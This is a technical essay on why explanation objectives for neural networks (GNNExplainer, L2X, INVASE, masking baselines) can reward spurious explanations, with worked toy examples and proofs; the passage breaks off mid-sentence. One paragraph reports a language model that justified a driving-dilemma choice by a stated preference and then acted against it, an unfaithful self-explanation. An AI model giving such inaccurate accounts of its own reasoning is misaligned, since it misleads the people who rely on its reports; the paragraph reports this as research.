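# Spurious explanations of neural networks: why explanation objectives can reward them, and which theoretical guarantees rule them out

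## Explanation objectives, and what makes an explanation spurious

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training fits to examples. Reading those numbers rarely shows why the network gave a particular output, such as labelling a knee X-ray arthritic or a film review positive. Explanation methods try to supply the reason, often as a short list of input features that the output supposedly depended on. Features are the parts of the input, such as pixels, words, measurements or graph edges.

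Many methods find the list by optimisation. They score each candidate list and return the one that scores best. This score, called the explanation objective, usually measures how well the listed features reproduce the network's output on their own, minus a penalty for length. The objective is appealing because a program can compute it without anyone knowing the right answer. But a network can return the same output from the listed features for a reason that played no part in the original computation, and this does not change the score.

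### The common form

An explanation of a model f at an input x = (x1, …, xd) keeps a set S of the features. A model built for d features cannot run on fewer, so the explanation method needs a rule for handling the others. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 existing methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the results. The removal rules include replacing features with zeros or another fixed baseline, with a blurred copy of the image, or with random draws from the data, and using a separate model trained to cope with missing features. With a rule fixed, every set S has a value u(S), such as the probability that the model gives to its original label when it receives only S.

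Methods that return a set then solve one of three closely related problems:

- maximise u(S) − λ|S|, where |S| counts the kept features and λ is the price of each one;
- maximise u(S) among all sets of a chosen size k;
- find the smallest S for which u(S) reaches a chosen threshold.

Here u(S) is the fidelity term and λ|S| is the size penalty. Solving the penalised problem exactly means checking all 2^d subsets, more than a billion for thirty features. Practical methods therefore relax the problem. Many replace the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, and adjust the mask by gradient descent.

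### A function with one idle feature

A small model shows the difficulty. Let f(x) = x1 OR NOT x2, where the input has three binary features and x3 does not appear in the formula. The output to explain is f(1,1,1) = 1. The output is 1 because x1 is 1, which makes the OR true whatever the value of x2. If anything, x2 = 1 works against this output, because it makes NOT x2 false.

With baseline 0, we look for the best explanation of size one. The last column of the table gives the share of inputs on which f equals 1 among all inputs with the same kept value, and does not use the baseline.

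| Kept | Input the model receives | Output | Share of matching inputs with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1,0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | (0,1,0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| x3 | (0,0,1) | 1 | 3/4 |
| nothing | (0,0,0) | 1 | 3/4 |

The set {x3} ties with {x1} because masking replaced x2 with 0. This made NOT x2 true, which restored the output even though NOT x2 was false in the original input. An optimiser working from the third column therefore has no reason to prefer either set. The example fixes the size at one because, under a size penalty, the empty set in the bottom row would win despite naming no features. A stricter test, which fixes the kept feature and tries every combination of values for the others, rejects {x3} because f(0,1,1) = 0.

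Feature i is *unused* if f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs that differ only in feature i. Here x3 is unused, while x1 and x2 are not. A *spurious explanation* is one that scores well on its objective but names features or mechanisms the model did not rely on for the output in question. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in much the same way, for explanations that lie outside the genuine rationale of a prediction. "Rely on" is harder to define than "unused". Unused features such as x3 make the clearest counterexamples because nobody can argue that the model relied on them, whereas someone could argue over whether the output at (1,1,1) depended on x2, which f does use on other inputs.

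*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes two faults in the explanations that language models write about their own answers. A "spurious attribution" credits a feature that does not influence the model's behaviour, and a "critical omission" leaves out one that does. In one of the paper's cases, GPT-5.2 justified a choice in a driving dilemma by a general preference for staying on course over swerving, then chose against that preference in a related scenario.

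### Mutual information and its stand-in

Papers in this field often state the fidelity term as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For random variables X and Y with joint distribution p,

I(X;Y) = E[ log ( p(X,Y) / (p(X) p(Y)) ) ],

where E is the average over the joint distribution. The value is zero when X and Y are independent. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, proposed a method known as L2X that chooses k features for each input so as to maximise I(X_S;Y), with Y the model's response and X_S the kept features.

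For a given set S, mutual information equals H(Y) − H(Y|X_S), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty. H(Y) is the same whichever features the method keeps, so maximizing mutual information means minimizing H(Y|X_S), the average of −log P(Y|X_S). But P(Y|X_S) is the model's response averaged over all the inputs that share the kept values, which can't be computed for a large model. Chen and colleagues therefore replace P with a trainable distribution Q. The average of −log Q(Y|X_S) is a cross-entropy. It is never smaller than the entropy it replaces, and equals it only when Q matches P, so minimizing it raises a lower bound on the mutual information. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, start instead from the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the gap between two distributions) between the label's distribution given all the features and its distribution given only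 the selected ones. They derive the same objective, cross-entropy plus λ times the size of the selection.

Suppose all eight inputs in the three-feature example are equally likely. The output is then 1 on six of them, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing x1 or x2 alone removes 0.31 bits, and knowing x3 removes none. So x3 has zero mutual information with the output in the strict sense, although it received the maximum masked score. The two measures differ because P(Y|X_S) averages over the possible values of the removed features, whereas masking runs the model on a single filled-in input and uses the result in place of that average.

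That does not quite justify going back to the strict quantity. If x3 equaled x1 on every input in the data, it would carry exactly as much information about the output as x1 does, even though f ignores it. A feature like that is a proxy feature, and even an exact estimate of mutual information would not show that f ignores it.

### Three settings

**Masks for a fixed model.** These methods take a trained model and search for a separate mask for each input. The standard example is GNNExplainer, which explains graph neural networks (networks whose input is a graph of nodes and edges). *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) looks for a small subgraph that maximises a quantity written as mutual information with the prediction. However, the conditional term in the formula is the model's uncertainty when it runs on that one subgraph, so the objective falls on the masked side of the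 distinction above. Since a graph has exponentially many subgraphs, the method gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises the cross-entropy between the label and the model's output on the weighted graph. Further terms penalise the sum of the weights and push each weight towards 0 or 1. The method then discards edges whose weights fall below a threshold.

Zhao and colleagues group this method and several successors as "label preserving" and illustrate a problem with them using a model trained to judge the sentiment of sentences. One sentence says that a film will not win awards but will "definitely win some hearts", and the model labels it positive. With the same model and sentence, GNNExplainer explained the label with "definitely win some hearts" on one run and "win academy awards" on another. The two runs show that the objective did not single out one explanation. We can't tell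 from them which one was spurious, because nobody knows what the network relied on.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) points out another problem with masking inputs to a fixed model. An input full of default values comes from a different distribution than the training data, so training doesn't constrain what the model does with it.

**A selector trained with a predictor.** L2X and a related method, INVASE, avoid that problem by training two new networks together. The selector reads the whole input and chooses features. The predictor is trained to predict the answer from the masked input, which contains only those features. In Jethani and colleagues' formulation, training maximises the average of log q(y | masked x) − λR(s), where q is the predictor's probability for the correct answer y, s is the selection and R grows with its size. However, the score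 now measures the predictor's performance instead of f's, and the two networks can learn an encoding, in which the choice of features itself reveals the answer.

Self-explaining graph networks have the same two-part design, except that the two parts together are the model, with no separate f. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) show that if such a network is perfectly accurate and its selector makes hard yes-or-no choices, the usual training losses reach their minimum exactly when every explanation is a smallest subgraph that keeps the label. They call these subgraphs "trivial explanations".

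**Explanations of internal parts.** In the common form, S need not list input features. Covert and colleagues note that removal also works on a hidden layer, or on any node of a computation, so S may list components inside the network. The question is then which components produce the output, and by what steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also match the model's activations layer by layer.

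Two different programs compute the example function. One computes NOT x2 and then takes the OR with x1. The other computes x2 AND NOT x1 and negates the result. They agree on all eight inputs, so comparing outputs cannot reveal which of the two a network has learned.

### Odd explanations that are correct

In machine learning, "spurious" has an older use, describing a *correlation* in the training data that has no real bearing on the task. An explanation that reveals a faulty model's reliance on such a correlation is a good explanation. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built both models that relied on such correlations and models that did not. In one task, they stamped a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of one age group and trained models on the result. To check for reliance, they added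 the tag to untagged inputs that the model had assigned to another group and recorded how often the prediction switched to the tagged group. They counted a model as spurious if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if the rate stayed below 10 per cent for every signal they tested. A heat map that highlights the tag is therefore right about a spurious model and wrong about a normal one, though the two heat maps may look identical.

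So the oddness of an explanation is poor evidence against it. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes image classifiers in words using only their output probabilities, found that general signs of outdoor sport dominated the description of a "baseball player" class, and that the classifier confused the class with soccer. The paper suggests that a low score for resemblance to the intended concept may reflect bias in the model. A poor description method would also produce low scores, and only a separate test of the model can show which is the cause. *UNMASK* (2026) provides a suitable test for text classifiers. It collects examples that contain a suspect cue but whose correct label contradicts the cue's usual label, and checks whether the model still predicts the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent.

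Several explanations can also be equally true. Azzolin and colleagues consider a classifier that accepts any graph with at least one edge. Each edge of a triangle is a complete reason for accepting it, so a method that returns a different edge on each run is still correct. They then consider a classifier that accepts a graph only if every node has a neighbour. A single edge with its two endpoints still passes, so the optimal explanations of the triangle are the same three edges, even though the new classifier's output depends on all three nodes.

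The problem is more serious when explaining the new classifier's rejections. For example, it rejects a graph with nodes u1, u2 and u3 and a single edge between u1 and u2, because u3 has no neighbour. But any node kept by itself has no neighbour, so {u1} preserves the rejection as well as {u3} does. As with x3, the removal itself creates the reason, since u1 has no neighbour only once u2 is removed.

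Standard measures of faithfulness conflict, so they cannot settle which explanations are true and which are spurious. Azzolin and colleagues examine one that combines sufficiency (whether the output stays the same when everything outside the explanation changes) with necessity (whether the output changes when the explanation does). For the triangle and the any-edge classifier, a single edge gets the maximum score for sufficiency but zero for necessity, since deleting it leaves two other edges, so the combined score is zero even though the explanation is correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three criteria and shows that no two of them always rank explanations in the same order. Whether an explanation is spurious depends on the model, and a low score on one of these measures does not establish that it is.

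### Counterexamples, planted features and theorems

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether an objective can be trusted, and none can replace the others. A single counterexample such as {x3} refutes the general claim that an explanation with the best possible score must name features the model uses, but it does not show how often this failure occurs in trained networks.

Experiments with planted features can measure that under the conditions the experimenter sets up, provided the right answer is known. Chen and colleagues tested L2X on synthetic data in which, for one task, only the first two of ten features determined the label. A network trained on such data might still use other features, so Adebayo and colleagues checked directly what their models relied on. *GridVQA-X* (2026) uses training to shape this reliance. One model must use the correct spatial relations to answer questions about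 images, while another bypasses them and uses planted statistical cues.

A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, so the conditions deserve as much attention as the conclusion. Azzolin and colleagues' result on training losses assumes perfect accuracy and hard selections. Ying and colleagues replace the average over many subgraphs with one weighted graph, and justify this with an inequality that holds if the objective is convex. They write that it is not convex for neural networks, and rely instead on their observation that the search often reaches good explanations.

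## Counterexamples with a fixed model: masked inputs that give the same output for another reason

Methods that mask the inputs of a frozen model rely on the assumption that if the model gives the same output on a masked input, it does so for the same reason. GNNExplainer is a good example for examining this assumption because several later methods adopted its objective.

### What GNNExplainer optimises

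Leaving node features aside, Ying and colleagues start from the problem

maximise H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S) over subgraphs G_S of limited size.

Since H(Y) is constant, only the second term matters, and it measures how confident the network is on G_S, whichever label it predicts. Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives the original label probability 0.9 on one subgraph and 0.01 on another. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.08 bits, so the second subgraph scores better even though it changes the network's prediction.

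The version that Ying and colleagues recommend for explaining a particular label y does not have this fault:

minimise −log P(Y = y | G = A ⊙ σ(M)).

Here A is the table of edges, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and M holds one trainable number per edge. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalties that most implementations add. They are α times the sum of the edge weights ω, plus β times the average over edges of −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω). The second penalty is again an entropy, which is zero when every weight is 0 or 1 and largest when every weight is 1/2.

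Even this version of the objective can reward a subgraph that changes the network's output. If the network gave the label probability 0.6 on the full graph, a subgraph that raises it to 0.99 scores better than one that reproduces 0.6, so the search can improve the score by discarding evidence against the label. He et al. trained a one-layer network to judge whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer kept the edges that supported the answer and gave zero weight both to the edges that opposed it and to the edges to grey nodes, which are irrelevant to the answer. The grey edges reached zero only because of the size penalty. Their weights barely affect the network's output, so without the penalty they would have stayed near their starting values.

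### A half-weight mask that beats the right answer

A network trained on unweighted graphs has only ever received edges that are present or absent. During the search it receives edges at weight 0.3 or 0.7. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, uses the name "introduced evidence" for the risk that such in-between values add meaning or noise of their own. A function of two features is enough to show the risk:

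f(x1, x3) = x1 + max(0, 1 − 4|x3 − 1/2|), where every real input is 0 or 1.

The second term is 0 at x3 = 0 and x3 = 1, so on real inputs x3 has no effect and f equals x1. At x3 = 1/2, the second term is 1. For the input (1, 1), whose output is 1, we look for the mask (m1, m3) that minimises the error |f(m1x1, m3x3) − f(x1, x3)| plus λ(m1 + m3).

| Mask | Input the model receives | Output | Error | Size |
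|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The true mask (1, 0) and the spurious mask (0, 0.5) both reproduce the output, but the spurious one has half the penalty. For every λ between 0 and 2, it is the best of all masks with weights in [0, 1]. The relaxation to fractional weights alone causes this failure, because the true mask would be best for any λ below 1 if the weights had to be 0 or 1.

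Gradient descent also finds the spurious mask when it starts from the full input with λ below 1 and takes small steps. The weight m3 shrinks, because this reduces the mask's size without changing the output, until it reaches 3/4 and the second term begins to rise. Then m1 can fall as the second term compensates, and the total size keeps dropping until the mask reaches (0, 0.5). Starting at (0.5, 0.5) leads to the same mask, while starting with m3 below 1/4 leads to the true one. GNNExplainer starts from random weights, so different runs can end at different masks.

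An ordinary small network can compute this function. The second term equals 4 max(0, x3 − 1/4) − 8 max(0, x3 − 1/2) + 4 max(0, x3 − 3/4), which takes three ReLU hidden units. This term is zero when x3 is 0 or 1, so training only on those values neither favors nor discourages the bump between them.

The entropy penalty can reverse the ranking of the two masks. It adds β(ln 2)/2 to the spurious mask's loss and nothing to the true mask's, so the true mask has the lower loss once β exceeds about 1.44λ. In a real network, nobody knows this threshold. A large β also pushes each mask weight towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, before the output has had much influence on it. *RISE* (Qu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that these penalties compete with the main objective and need careful tuning.

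They also show that, once the method turns the weights into yes-or-no choices, the loss of the final subgraph is at most the loss of the soft mask plus the difference between the network's outputs on the soft and final versions. The optimiser minimises only the first term. In the example, the soft mask's loss is 0. Thresholding then keeps x3, which has the larger weight, so the model receives (0, 1) and returns 0, which makes the difference 1. Running the model once more on the final choice would catch this particular failure.

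Qu and colleagues' own method, built for three-dimensional molecular graphs, gives each atom a radius and keeps only the edges shorter than that radius. They present the method as needing no relaxation, but to obtain gradients they use a smooth function that approaches 0 or 1 on either side of the radius, so edges close to the radius can still carry partial weights during the search. For ethane, the method returns exactly the chemical bonds. However, bonded atoms are also the closest ones, so a method that can keep only the shortest edges will tend to return bonds when it may keep only a few edges, whatever the network relied on.

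The analysis by He and colleagues indicates when soft masks are safe. With the other weights fixed and the penalties ignored, an edge's best weight is 1 if the output for the label rises all the way as that weight goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the output falls all the way. A partial weight can be best only if the output changes direction in between, as it does for x3. They checked trained networks at weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05, and found such changes for few edges in node classification but for almost all edges in graph classification. Some of these changes are dips, which don't favor a partial weight, and He and colleagues suggest that the penalties may still steer the search to sensible edges. Their measurements therefore don't show how often a spurious mask scores best.

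### Two causes of a misleading match

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gave a causal analysis of these failures, and Zhao and colleagues repeated and extended it in their 2023 paper. They divide the network into a part that turns a graph into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents it internally) and a part that turns the embedding into a label. Normally the first part extracts certain patterns from the graph, the "causal factors", and these determine the label. A masked graph can keep the label without keeping those patterns, for either of two reasons:

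- The masked graph lies outside the training distribution. Its embedding is then far from any that the network met in training, and the label it produces is unreliable. Deleting atoms or bonds, for example, can leave a molecule that could not exist.
- The network extracts different causal factors from the masked graph, and these happen to lead to the same label.

The half-weight mask is an example of the first, since no real input has x3 = 1/2. The function from the previous section, x1 OR NOT x2 with x3 idle, shows the second on its own. Masking turned (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 1), which is a normal input. The output stayed at 1 because x2 had become 0. So a method that kept every masked input within the training distribution could still return a spurious explanation.

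The film review example is harder to classify. GNNExplainer returned "definitely win some hearts" on the first run and "win academy awards" on the second, but the full sentence says that the film "isn't going to win any academy awards". The mask drops the negation, so the remaining words read as praise, and a network could well label them positive for that reason. In the full sentence the same words count against the film, if anything, so the second run would then be a case of different causal factors. But a handful of words with most of the grammatical links missing is unlike the sentences the network was trained on, which could explain the label instead. The label is the same in either case, so a search that uses only the label can't distinguish the two causes.

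Zhao and colleagues' causal diagram shows the distribution of graphs as a confounder, something that influences both the graph and the predicted label. This is true only loosely, because a frozen network's output depends only on the graph it receives. The distribution had its influence earlier, during training, when it determined the network's behaviour on some inputs but not on others. Their remedy is an extra term that rewards a subgraph whose embeddings resemble those of the original graph, which addresses both causes at once.

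### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

Hase and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that testing a network on inputs it was never trained to handle is a problem because the output then depends partly on its random initial weights and the model's built-in tendencies. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, so Hase and colleagues call explanations that mix in these other influences "socially misaligned".

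A network that returns x1 agrees with the two-feature function f on all four real inputs, so real data cannot distinguish them, and one training run could produce f while another produces x1. The search over soft masks would explain the network that returns x1 by x1, and the network that computes f by x3.

The explanation correctly finds that the second network has a bump at x3 = 1/2, which is useful to know if someone might give the network such a value. But it does not explain why the network returned 1 on the input (1, 1), because the bump contributed nothing to that output.

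Hase and colleagues compared several search methods on six text-classification datasets and found that only their own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently beat random search. But a stronger search will not help when a spurious explanation has the best score, because it will find that explanation more often.

### Other baselines

Replacing removed features with zeros causes trouble in both toy examples, so an obvious repair is to replace them with something else. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from a text and found that some produce inputs further from the training distribution than others. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes between a fixed baseline, values sampled from a distribution given the kept features, and values that an adversary picks to change the output. Testing with adversarial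 values is much stricter than testing with the other two, which are the usual choices when searching for masks.

**Fixed values.** Masking with a fixed baseline has no effect on features that already have that value. With baseline 1, every mask leaves the input (1, 1) unchanged, so the empty explanation scores best. The baseline may also favour some label. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) addresses this second problem for masks on a frozen text classifier, where each word is a vector and a removed word becomes the zero vector. The method requires the classifier to give all labels roughly equal probability both on a blank text and on a fully masked one.

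This check is sensible and would have exposed the OR example, where an input of all zeros already gave output 1. However, it tests only the blank input. In the two-feature example, f(0, 0) = 0, yet the mask (0, 0.5) still scores best. Halving a word's vector also produces a vector that usually belongs to no word.

Filling the masked parts of an image with a blurred copy looks less artificial than blacking them out, but blurring removes only fine detail. A clear blue sky stays blue when blurred, so a network that recognises sky by its colour gives the same output even when the whole image is blurred. The explanation that scores best then selects no pixels, although the network used every part of the sky. If the network does rely on fine detail, a blurred region beside a sharp one may still be unlike anything in its training data.

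**Random draws.** Ying and colleagues noticed that masking with zeros hides important features whose values are close to zero. For node features, they therefore replace x with z + (x − z)m, where m is the mask and z is a value drawn from the data. In the two-feature example, with each z equally likely to be 0 or 1, the true mask gives an output of 1 on every draw. The mask (0, 0.5) gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four equally likely draws, an average error of 1/2. For λ below 1/2, the true mask is now the best of all masks.

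But the repair fails if a method averages the outputs before comparing them with the original. The average of 0, 1, 1 and 2 is 1, which equals the original output, so the method would compute zero error for the spurious mask and still select it for its size.

Drawing each feature separately also produces combinations of values that never occur. Drawing the missing values conditional on the kept ones avoids this, but it gives credit to proxy features. Suppose x3 equals x1 throughout the data. If the explanation keeps only x3 = 1, the sampler fills in x1 = 1, and the model returns the original output because of the x1 value that the sampler supplied.

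**Noise and learned values on graphs.** Some graph methods combine yes-or-no masks with a new baseline. ZORRO adds one node or feature at a time and fills the rest with random noise. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, yes-or-no masks avoid introduced evidence because they add no new numerical values. That argument fails in the OR example, where 0 was an ordinary value for x2 and still supplied the reason for the output. GraphMask, another method in the survey, replaces dropped edges with learned vectors. If training adjusts those vectors to preserve the network's predictions, the vectors can supply part of the prediction themselves.

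### Training on masked inputs

The remaining option, proposed by Hase and colleagues, is to train the network on inputs with features removed as well as on complete inputs, so that its behaviour on masked inputs reflects data instead of chance. The network also needs a way to distinguish a removed feature from a real zero, because otherwise (0, 0, 1) could mean either that x1 and x2 are 0 or that they are missing.

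This works only if one can still choose how to train the model. If a network is already in use, retraining it produces a different network, and an explanation of the new one may not hold for the old. Training a second network just to handle masked inputs leaves the original unchanged, but the score then measures the second network's behaviour. Hase and colleagues object to that approach too.

The training masks also have to resemble the masks that the search will try. Ellinson and colleagues compared their method with REAL-X, a method from Jethani and colleagues that trains its predictor on masks that keep each feature with probability one half. REAL-X predicted less accurately, and Ellinson and colleagues think this is probably because its predictor handled very sparse inputs poorly. This is plausible because, with 100 features, the chance that a REAL-X training mask keeps five or fewer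 is about one in 10²². Training on sparser masks would reduce the mismatch.

Explanations that select proxy features can score well even after perfect training on masked inputs. Suppose the original network uses only x1, and x3 equals x1 throughout the data. In many of the masked training inputs, x1 is missing but x3 is present, so the retrained network learns to get the correct answer from x3. The explanation {x3} then scores as well as {x1}, even though the original network ignored x3.

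## Proofs that a trained selector can pass the answer through its choice of features

A predictor trained on random masks can rely on proxy features. L2X and INVASE have a further problem because they train the predictor only on masks that the selector produces. Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective shared by the selector and predictor can reach its best value even when the selected features have nothing to do with the answer.

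The trouble starts with the order of events. If someone fixes the set S in advance, the predictor has only the values of those features to work with. But the selector picks S after reading the whole input, so the choice depends on the input, and the predictor can tell what the choice was from which positions are filled. Training therefore raises a bound on

I(S, X_S; Y) = I(S; Y) + I(X_S; Y | S).

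The first term on the right is the information in the choice of features, and the second is the information their values add. A reader of the explanation assumes that the values matter, but the objective rewards both terms equally, and obtaining the first often incurs a smaller size penalty.

### A code that uses the idle feature

The function x1 OR NOT x2, which does not depend on x3, is small enough that we can write out a complete code for it. Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely and each kept feature adds a penalty of λ. The table compares a selection whose values determine the output with one that only encodes the output in the choice of features.

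| Inputs | Output | Features that settle the output | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 (four inputs) | 1 | x1 | nothing |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 (two inputs) | 1 | x2 | nothing |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 (two inputs) | 0 | x1 and x2 | x3 |
| Average number kept | | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Under the code, the predictor outputs 1 when it receives nothing and 0 when it receives x3, whatever the value of x3. Both selections allow perfect predictions, so only the penalty differs, and it is lower under the code by an average of λ per input. No other pair of networks does better for any λ between 0 and about 2.2. Above that, selecting nothing for every input is best.

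So the top-scoring explanation of every output of 0 is a feature that the function never uses. The choice of features resolves all 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the output, without any help from the value of x3. This code works only with a trained predictor. If f itself makes the predictions, with removed features set to a baseline of 0, keeping only x3 gives an output of 1 on both inputs where the output should be 0.

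### One feature is enough

Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues generalises the example. Suppose the label is a deterministic function of D features and takes at most D values, and the penalty rises with each feature the selector keeps. Then, at the optimum of the joint objective, the selector never keeps more than one feature.

The selector can assign a different feature to each class, determine the class from the full input, and keep only that class's feature. The predictor can then identify the class from the position of the kept feature and give the correct class probability 1 every time, so the average log-probability is 0, the highest possible value.

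No pair of networks that keeps two or more features on some inputs is optimal. We can leave its behaviour unchanged on inputs where it keeps no features and use the code on all others. No input then gets a worse prediction or a larger penalty, and the penalty falls on inputs where the pair kept several features.

Jethani and colleagues argue by counting bits, which also shows how much room the code has. A mask over D features that keeps at most n of them can take

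C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,n)

different forms, where C(D,i) is the number of ways to choose i features from D. Naming one of K classes takes log₂ K bits. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so choosing one pixel can carry log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, while ten digits need only log₂ 10, or about 3.3. With two pixels the capacity rises to about 18 bits.

There are roughly 8 × 10²⁸ ways to give each of the ten digits its own pixel, and the objective scores them all equally. Almost none of them is related to the shapes of the digits. L2X came close to such a solution in practice, reaching 96 per cent accuracy from a single selected pixel.

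The lemma assumes that removal replaces a feature with a marker outside its normal range. Such a marker solved a problem for models trained on masked inputs, but here it lets the predictor decode the answer from the selection. L2X instead multiplies the input by the mask, so a black pixel with value 0 looks the same whether or not the selector kept it. A code for L2X must therefore use nonzero pixels, but there are still many to choose from. Ellinson and colleagues note that any constant can serve as a marker for a continuous feature, because real values almost never equal it exactly.

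The requirement of a deterministic label holds automatically when the goal is to explain a trained classifier, because y is then the classifier's own predicted label, which the input determines completely. This is true even when the data are noisy, as most real data are. The requirement K ≤ D is rarely a restriction either, since few tasks have more classes than features.

For uncertain labels, Jethani and colleagues prove a weaker result. Lemma 3 shows only that a code exists in which each mask stands for a list of class probabilities instead of a single class. With 11 features in total, 67 masks keep at most two features, which is enough to express the probability of a yes-or-no label to within 0.8 of a percentage point. Whether such a code scores better than a genuine selection depends on λ and on how many features the genuine selection needs.

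To use these codes, the selector must first solve the classification task itself, which it usually can in practice. In their tests on digits, for example, Jethani and colleagues gave the selector three hidden layers and the predictor two.

The problem can also arise without masks. Some methods explain each prediction with a small linear model, and one could train a single network to output its coefficients for any input. Jethani and colleagues warn that the coefficients could then encode the answer. In the simplest case, every feature gets a weight of zero and the constant term equals the prediction.

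### Features that only decide the branch

A selector can also choose relevant features but leave one out, encoding its value in the choice of the others. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, patients arrive at a hospital with chest pain. If a patient has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, cardiac imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, the heart may not be the cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can keep the cardiac images for the first group and the X-ray for the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from the kind of image it receives, so the selector doesn't need to include the blood test.

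Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature here because it affects only which branch of a decision tree applies. Their Lemma 2 assumes that the label comes from such a tree and that each leaf uses a different set of features. If the penalty increases with the number of selected features, the joint objective favors a selection that omits the control flow features.

The proof compares two selectors. One keeps every feature on the path through the tree, including those in the final leaf, and the other keeps only the leaf's features. Since no two leaves have the same set of features, the set identifies the leaf, and the predictor can apply the right formula in either case. Both selectors reach the same average log-probability, so the second does better because its penalty is smaller. In one of the paper's trees, the sign of x11 decides whether the label depends on features 1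 to 8 or on features 4 to 10. The second selector leaves out x11, which lowers its penalty by λ on every input.

This comparison shows that including x11 is never best, but it doesn't show that the best selection keeps the leaf features. A code of the kind in Lemma 3 might need only two features where the leaf needs seven or eight, and it would then give a better objective value for a large enough λ. When the best selection does keep the leaf features, the explanation includes features that matter but omits another that also matters, so the error is a critical omission and not a spurious attribution.

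Ellinson and colleagues extend the result to what they call switch features, which affect the response only through which of several ranges their value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20 °C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is warmer. Temperature is the switch feature, and it matters every day. If half the days are warm, the possible selections compare as follows.

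| Rule | Kept on cold days | Kept on warm days | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything that matters | temperature, coffee, hot chocolate | temperature, coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | 3.5 |
| Omit temperature on warm days | temperature, coffee, hot chocolate | coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | 3 |
| Omit temperature every day | coffee, hot chocolate | coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | 2.5 |

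All three rules give the predictor enough information to predict the profit as accurately as possible. Ellinson and colleagues use the second rule, in which a missing temperature means a warm day. The third rule selects even fewer features, and Lemma 2 covers it because the two lists of drinks differ.

The new theorem matters when both branches use the same list of features. Suppose the café sells only coffee, and earns three pounds a cup on cold days and two on warm ones. Both branches use only the number of cups sold, so Lemma 2 does not apply. If the selector omitted temperature every day, the predictor could not determine which price to use. The selector can still omit it on warm days only, because the predictor can then infer the price from whether temperature is included.

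The theorem requires that the response Y depend on the switch feature X_i even when the other features are known, and that the exact value of X_i make no further difference once its range is also known. Ellinson and colleagues also assume that λ is small enough that a selector trained on the intended loss would keep every important feature. They then choose one range A, drop X_i whenever it falls in A, and let the predictor use its absence as evidence that it was in A. The predictions stay the same, but the average penalty falls by λ times the probability of A. The selection that minimises the usual training loss therefore differs from the one that minimises the intended loss.

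The two losses differ only in which predictors they allow. A masked vector contains the same information as a list of the kept features with their values. The intended loss requires the predictor to be the true conditional distribution of Y given those values, while the training loss allows any function that fits, including one that uses which features are masked to predict Y.

Choosing the most likely range shows that training can reach a lower loss than the intended solution while omitting X_i with that range's probability. If 70 per cent of days are cold, an explanation that leaves out temperature on 70 per cent of days has a lower loss than the correct one. Ellinson and colleagues stress that this is an existence result. Training may never find the code, and other codes may omit the feature more often.

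That second caveat affects how to interpret their tests, in which INVASE identified a switch feature about half the time, close to the 50 per cent rate in the corollary. The branches in those tests use different features, so by Lemma 2 the best-scoring selection always omits the switch. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's occasional correct answers on such data to incomplete optimisation, which implies that a better optimiser would have given worse explanations.

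### Nodes that appear in every graph

Every image of a given size has the same pixel positions, so a selector can always use them as a code. Graphs vary in size and their nodes have no fixed order, but *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that an anchor set can take the place of fixed positions. An anchor set is a collection of single nodes, one for each class, that appear in every graph in the data. Because these nodes are always there, their presence gives no information about the label.

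Their theorem concerns self-explaining graph networks, whose selector and predictor go by the names extractor and classifier. It makes four assumptions:

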